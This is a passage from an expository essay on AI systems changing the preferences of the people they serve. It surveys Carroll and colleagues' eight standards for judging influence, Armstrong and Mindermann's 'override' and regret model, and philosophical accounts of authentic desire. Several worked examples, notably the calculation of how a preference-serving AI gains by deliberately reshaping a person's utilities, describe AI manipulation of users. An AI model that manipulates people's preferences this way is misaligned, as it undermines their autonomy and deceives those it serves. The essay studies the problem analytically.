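The original Bob would not want to see the theories even if he came to believe them, while the conspiracy theorist would want to see them even if he stopped believing them.

Suppose the designers tell the system to maximise Bob's satisfaction at each moment. The first act of influence costs 100, because the original Bob evaluates it, and each later one earns 100. Over H steps, constant influence earns

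−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100H − 200

and leaving him alone earns 10H. With two steps, influence loses by 0 to 20. With three, it wins by 100 to 30, and for any longer horizon it wins by more.

Suppose the designers score every step by Bob's initial preferences instead. Ten steps of conspiracy theories then earn −1,000, and ten steps of leaving him alone earn 100. The best policy under either set of Bob's preferences is the worst under the other, so no policy is optimal under both, which makes the case *normatively ambiguous*.

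Maximising satisfaction at each moment also means adding the rewards of two different Bobs, which may be on different scales. Dividing the conspiracy theorist's rewards by 100 doesn't change his choices, but ten steps of influence now total −100 + 9 = −91, and converting him is never the better option, however long the horizon.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers dispute such comparisons. They also consider the reply that if Bob dreaded a lifetime of conspiracy theories, he would have rated the first step far below −100. But the conspiracy-theorist Bob could then raise his own ratings too, and the two Bobs could keep making their ratings more extreme without end.

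The example may seem especially disturbing because we assume that Bob comes to believe false things. If that is all that happened to him, a fairly good answer is to score each step as he would if his beliefs were correct, an option Carroll and colleagues mention. This works for the agent that read the forged note, since with correct beliefs it would value going in at −7. It doesn't help with the agent whose preference the adversary reversed, because that agent's beliefs about the room are already correct.

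### Eight standards

Judging by initial preferences protects Bob only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first interacts with him, the same standard requires the system to keep him one, and to convert him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

The initial standard can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI system could motivate him to start. Once he is a poet, he will hate it and rate each further step of that life at −10. By his initial preferences, the system should still push him into poetry and keep him there.

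Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. The table shows what each recommends for Bob and for Derek, starting from their original preferences.

| Standard | Which preferences judge each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | those the person has at that step | influence | leave alone |
| Final | those the person ends up with | influence | influence until the last step |
| Initial | those the person started with | leave alone | influence |
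| Natural shifts | those the person would have had without the system | leave alone | influence |
| Constrained real-time | those of that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | leave alone | leave alone |
| Myopic | those of that step, and the system plans only one step ahead | leave alone | influence |
| Privileged | one set that the designers choose | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
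| ParetoUD | all sets the person could have | leave alone | leave alone |

They find that every standard either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical. The final standard is the most permissive. It favours converting Bob even if the system acts only once, since he ends up rating that single act at 100. The privileged standard works if the designers choose the right preferences, but choosing them is the original problem.

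ParetoUD ("UD" stands for unambiguous desirability) is the researchers' own proposal. It allows a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could have. From the allowed policies, it selects one for which no other is better under some of these preferences and worse under none. At the door, it forbids sending the agent in blind, which is worth 2 by the new utilities but −7 by the old ones. It would allow a helper to look into the room first and send the agent in only if the prize is there, which is worth 1 by either set of utilities, against 0 for staying out.

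Such compromises exist only where the old and new preferences overlap, as they do here on the prize. Bob's old and new preferences don't overlap at all, so the system may not do anything for him. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive standard exists. They are still cautiously optimistic about building systems that behave acceptably, because people help each other without a theory of whose preferences count.

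### Treating the reversal as an override

Armstrong and Mindermann offer a different approach in an appendix to their paper on irrational agents. They keep the person's old reward function as the standard and describe the new behaviour as a failure to pursue it. They call this *overriding* the reward function, and they use the term broadly, for anything from manipulative advertisements to drug injections and coercive brain surgery. (In the earlier formal model, an override was only the replacement of a planner.)

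In their model, an outside party can leave a person alone or switch them to a policy that is best for some other reward function. They then consider two planners and two reward functions. One planner is always rational, and the other is rational until the switch but afterwards returns the new policy whatever the person wants. One reward function stays the same throughout, and the other changes at the switch to the one the outside party chose. This gives four combinations. Applied to an agent that goes through the door after the adversary's visit, they are:

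| Planner after the change | Wants after the change | Predicted behaviour | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| rational | new | enters | it has a new preference and pursues it |
| fixed on "enter" | new | enters | it has lost control, but happens to do what it now wants |
| fixed on "enter" | old | enters | it still wants to avoid B, and the adversary has overridden this |
| rational | old | stays out | does not fit the behaviour |

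Since the first three fit equally well, behaviour alone can't settle which is right, as with the other results on unknown planners. Armstrong and Mindermann find the third the most interesting, and they measure the override by its *regret*:

regret = V(the best the agent could have had) − V(what the agent gets)

where V measures value by the old reward function. At the door, the regret is 0 − (−7) = 7.

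Regret doesn't depend on the adversary's method. The forged note also produces a regret of 7, and so does weakening the aversion to −1, because in each case the agent goes in when it should have stayed out. Regret therefore measures how much harm the adversary did, judged by the agent's old preferences, but it doesn't help to distinguish a changed preference from a changed belief.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their definition has no natural zero. If an outside party could make a person perfectly rational and doesn't, the person's remaining mistakes also count as an override. Suppose an agent doubles the weight of bad outcomes, and the probability of B at a door is only 0.3. Going in is worth 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 5 = 0.5, but the agent calculates 0.3 × (−20) + 0.7 × 5 = −2.5 and stays out. Leaving the agent alone therefore has a regret of 0.5, while taking control of its body and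 making it go in has a regret of 0.

If we set the zero point at what the agent would have done if left alone, forcing it through the door would count as an improvement. This approach lacks some notion of "mental integrity" or "self-determination", which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge their model doesn't capture.

They also show why an AI system that serves a person's preferences might override them on purpose. Suppose the system is 99% sure that the old utilities are the right standard, but gives a 1% chance to whatever the agent wants after the change. It could raise the utility of B to 1,000, which makes going in worth 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 5 = 801 by the new utilities. By the system's own estimate, the change is then worth

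0.01 × 801 + 0.99 × (−7) = 1.08

which is better than the 0 for leaving the agent alone. Armstrong and Mindermann limit rewards to between −1 and 1, which rules out numbers this large. But the system can still gain if it finds a new preference that is very easy to satisfy and doesn't cost the old one much.

If we always keep the old preference as the standard, we have to treat every lasting change of taste as a malfunction. A person who used to find opera boring and now loves it would be malfunctioning whenever they chose to go. To handle such changes, we need a way to tell when a new preference has become the person's own.

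### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how their desires fit together when they act. People want things, and they also want some of their desires, rather than others, to move them to act. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes he could resist the craving, so the craving is in a sense not his own. A willing addict is glad to act on it. Frankfurt called someone who doesn't care which of their desires they act on a "wanton". On such *structural* accounts, a desire is a person's own if they endorse it now, whatever its origin.

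An altered agent can be in either position. Frankfurt's account fits the earlier example of the agent that assigned −3 to being the kind of agent that pursues B. That agent would have given something up to get its old preference back, so it did not regard the new desire as its own.

But suppose the adversary also changes the −3 to 3. Going in and staying as it is is then worth 2 + 3 = 5 to the agent, and it would give up as much as 5 units to avoid restoration. It now endorses its desire for B, so on a structural account the desire has become its own. It seems wrong that an adversary can make a desire more authentic by tampering more thoroughly.

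Philosophers discuss this problem through stories of brainwashing. In one by Alfred Mele, brainwashers secretly give Sally, a kind person, the values of a killer called Chuck, and she plans and commits a murder. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his killings but Sally isn't responsible for hers. Yet her desires can fit together just as Frankfurt requires, as *Threat from Manipulation Arguments* (2018) explains about a similar victim. We can also suppose that she responds to reasons and acts consistently with her new character. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, concludes that appealing to higher levels of desire can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination and manipulation can produce those desires too.

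Frankfurt's account had another weakness, even without an adversary. Gary Watson asked why a desire about desires should represent the person any more than an ordinary desire does. If it needs the backing of a still higher desire, the chain never ends. Frankfurt had answered that a person can end the chain by making a "decisive commitment", but he later admitted that this idea was "terribly obscure", as Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*.

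### Where the desire came from

*Historical* accounts also look at how a person came to have a desire. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 2020, first published in 1993) examines John Christman's version. On his account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. The lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational.

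The agent at the door would have given up as many as 10 units to prevent the change, so its desire for B fails this test even if the agent now endorses that desire. An adversary could try to pass the test by first making the agent approve of liking B, and only then raising B's utility. The agent wouldn't resist the second change, because by then it would welcome it. So we have to apply the test to the approval as well. The approval fails, because the agent would have resisted the first change.

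If we keep applying the test to earlier and earlier attitudes, we eventually reach ones that the agent had before it could reflect. *Bypassing* views avoid some of this difficulty by asking how the change affected the person's control over their own mind. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* lists the relevant capacities as those for critically assessing, endorsing and sustaining one's values. Sally's brainwashers bypassed all of these while she slept. A brain tumour could do the same, and on a bypassing view the lack of intent would make no difference. Rival views hold that the presence of a manipulator matters in itself, so they would treat an adversary and a tumour differently.

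Structuralists have a serious reply to historical accounts. Talbert, in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, points out that on these accounts, one of two psychological twins may be responsible for what they do and the other not, even though they behave identically and produce their actions in the same way. Nobody chose the character they started out with, either, so if people need control over where their values came from, perhaps nobody is free.

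The second objection is less troubling if a historical account only rules out certain histories. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, considers imaginary adults who have just come into existence, with no history of acting. They can't be responsible for anything if responsibility requires a history of the right kind, but they may be if it only requires lacking a history of the wrong kind, such as Sally's. *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* instead combines a historical requirement for mature agents with a nonhistorical account of beginners, such as toddlers.

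These debates are mostly about moral responsibility, and a desire could be someone's own in one sense without making them blameworthy. In the door example, the historical accounts seem more accurate, because they explain why the new preference doesn't become the agent's own even if the adversary also implants an endorsement of it.

### Education and therapy

Some reversals are welcome. Suppose B is a friendly dog, and the agent asks a therapist to help with its phobia of dogs. After some months, B's utility has risen from −10 to 1.25. The numbers are the same as for the adversary, but on both kinds of account the new preference is the agent's own, because the agent disowned its old fear, didn't resist the therapy, and endorses its new liking.

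Education is a harder case for historical accounts. Suppose a child resists piano lessons for years and grows up to love playing. Read strictly, Christman's conditions make the adult's love of playing suspect, because the child resisted its development. We could reply that the child's resistance wasn't rational enough to count, but an adversary who thinks poorly of its victim's judgement could say the same. A structural account can accept the pianist's love of playing as her own because she endorses it, but it is no better at distinguishing her from a child whom a sect has raised to love obedience and who also endorses what she was taught.

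According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, autonomy can't require people to create their desires from nothing, because then nobody would have it. People need only be able to assess their desires critically. The pianist can ask herself whether playing is worth the hours, and stop if it isn't. The child raised in the sect can do the same with obedience only if her upbringing left her able to question it.

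*Autonomy, History, and the Origins of Our Desires* develops a view between the two camps. A desire can be a person's own whatever its origin, provided the person has a history of engaging with it in the right way. The pianist has had decades to do so, but the altered agent has had no time, so its desire isn't yet its own, even if the adversary also implanted its endorsement of the desire. The desire could become its own if the agent lives with it, questions it and keeps it. This seems right for people who come to terms with a change that an illness or accident forced on them. It is harder to accept in the door case, because if the adversary isn't caught, the implanted desire may eventually become the agent's own, leaving nothing to restore.

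### Do the good cases have a different form?

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a formal standard can ever tell welcome influence from unwelcome. They argue from the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once a nudge has energised her, she values further nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100.

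These numbers are the same as Bob's, and so are the states, actions and transitions, so every recommendation in the table for Bob also applies to Diana. If we think the system should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, no standard based only on this structure can support both judgments. But Carroll and colleagues point out that nudging Diana may be paternalistic, and that she may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone.

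The argument shows that *this* description leaves out whatever distinguishes the two cases, but not that every formal description would. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model could be criticized as incomplete, but they expect that including everything relevant will be very hard in practice. One obvious addition is a person's preferences about being influenced. In their model, a reward function can't directly evaluate the change from one set of preferences to another, so it can't represent the fact that Diana hired the trainer to overrule her when she is tired. Including this kind of consent would distinguish her from Bob, but it wouldn't distinguish the pianist from the child of the sect, since neither consented to her upbringing.

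Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, objects that structural and historical accounts are both "formal", meaning that they let a person autonomously want anything at all and don't require any ability to recognise what is really worth wanting. Gerald Dworkin's account, which combines endorsement with freedom from coercion and manipulation, is formal too. Knutzen argues that such accounts make an arbitrary distinction between facts and values. At the door, a formal account can treat the agent that is wrong about what is in the room as less than fully autonomous, but may count an agent that can no longer see anything bad about B as fully autonomous.

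He makes a case for *normative-capacity* accounts, on which autonomous people must be able to recognise and respond to genuine reasons, though he doesn't claim to settle the matter. These accounts don't require any particular choice. The pianist counts as autonomous if she could still recognise a good reason to give up playing. The child of the sect doesn't if her upbringing has left her unable to recognise any reason to disobey. On these accounts, an adversary who implants an endorsement along with a desire doesn't make the agent autonomous if she can no longer see what is wrong with B.

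The drawback of a normative-capacity account is that somebody has to say which reasons are genuine. Many philosophers prefer formal accounts to avoid this, because it seems to give the state, or an AI system, grounds to overrule people for their own good. Knutzen replies that a normative-capacity account need not have troubling political implications. But an observer who adopts one can't stay neutral about B, because they have to decide whether anything is bad about B before they can decide whether the agent at the door has lost the ability to see it.
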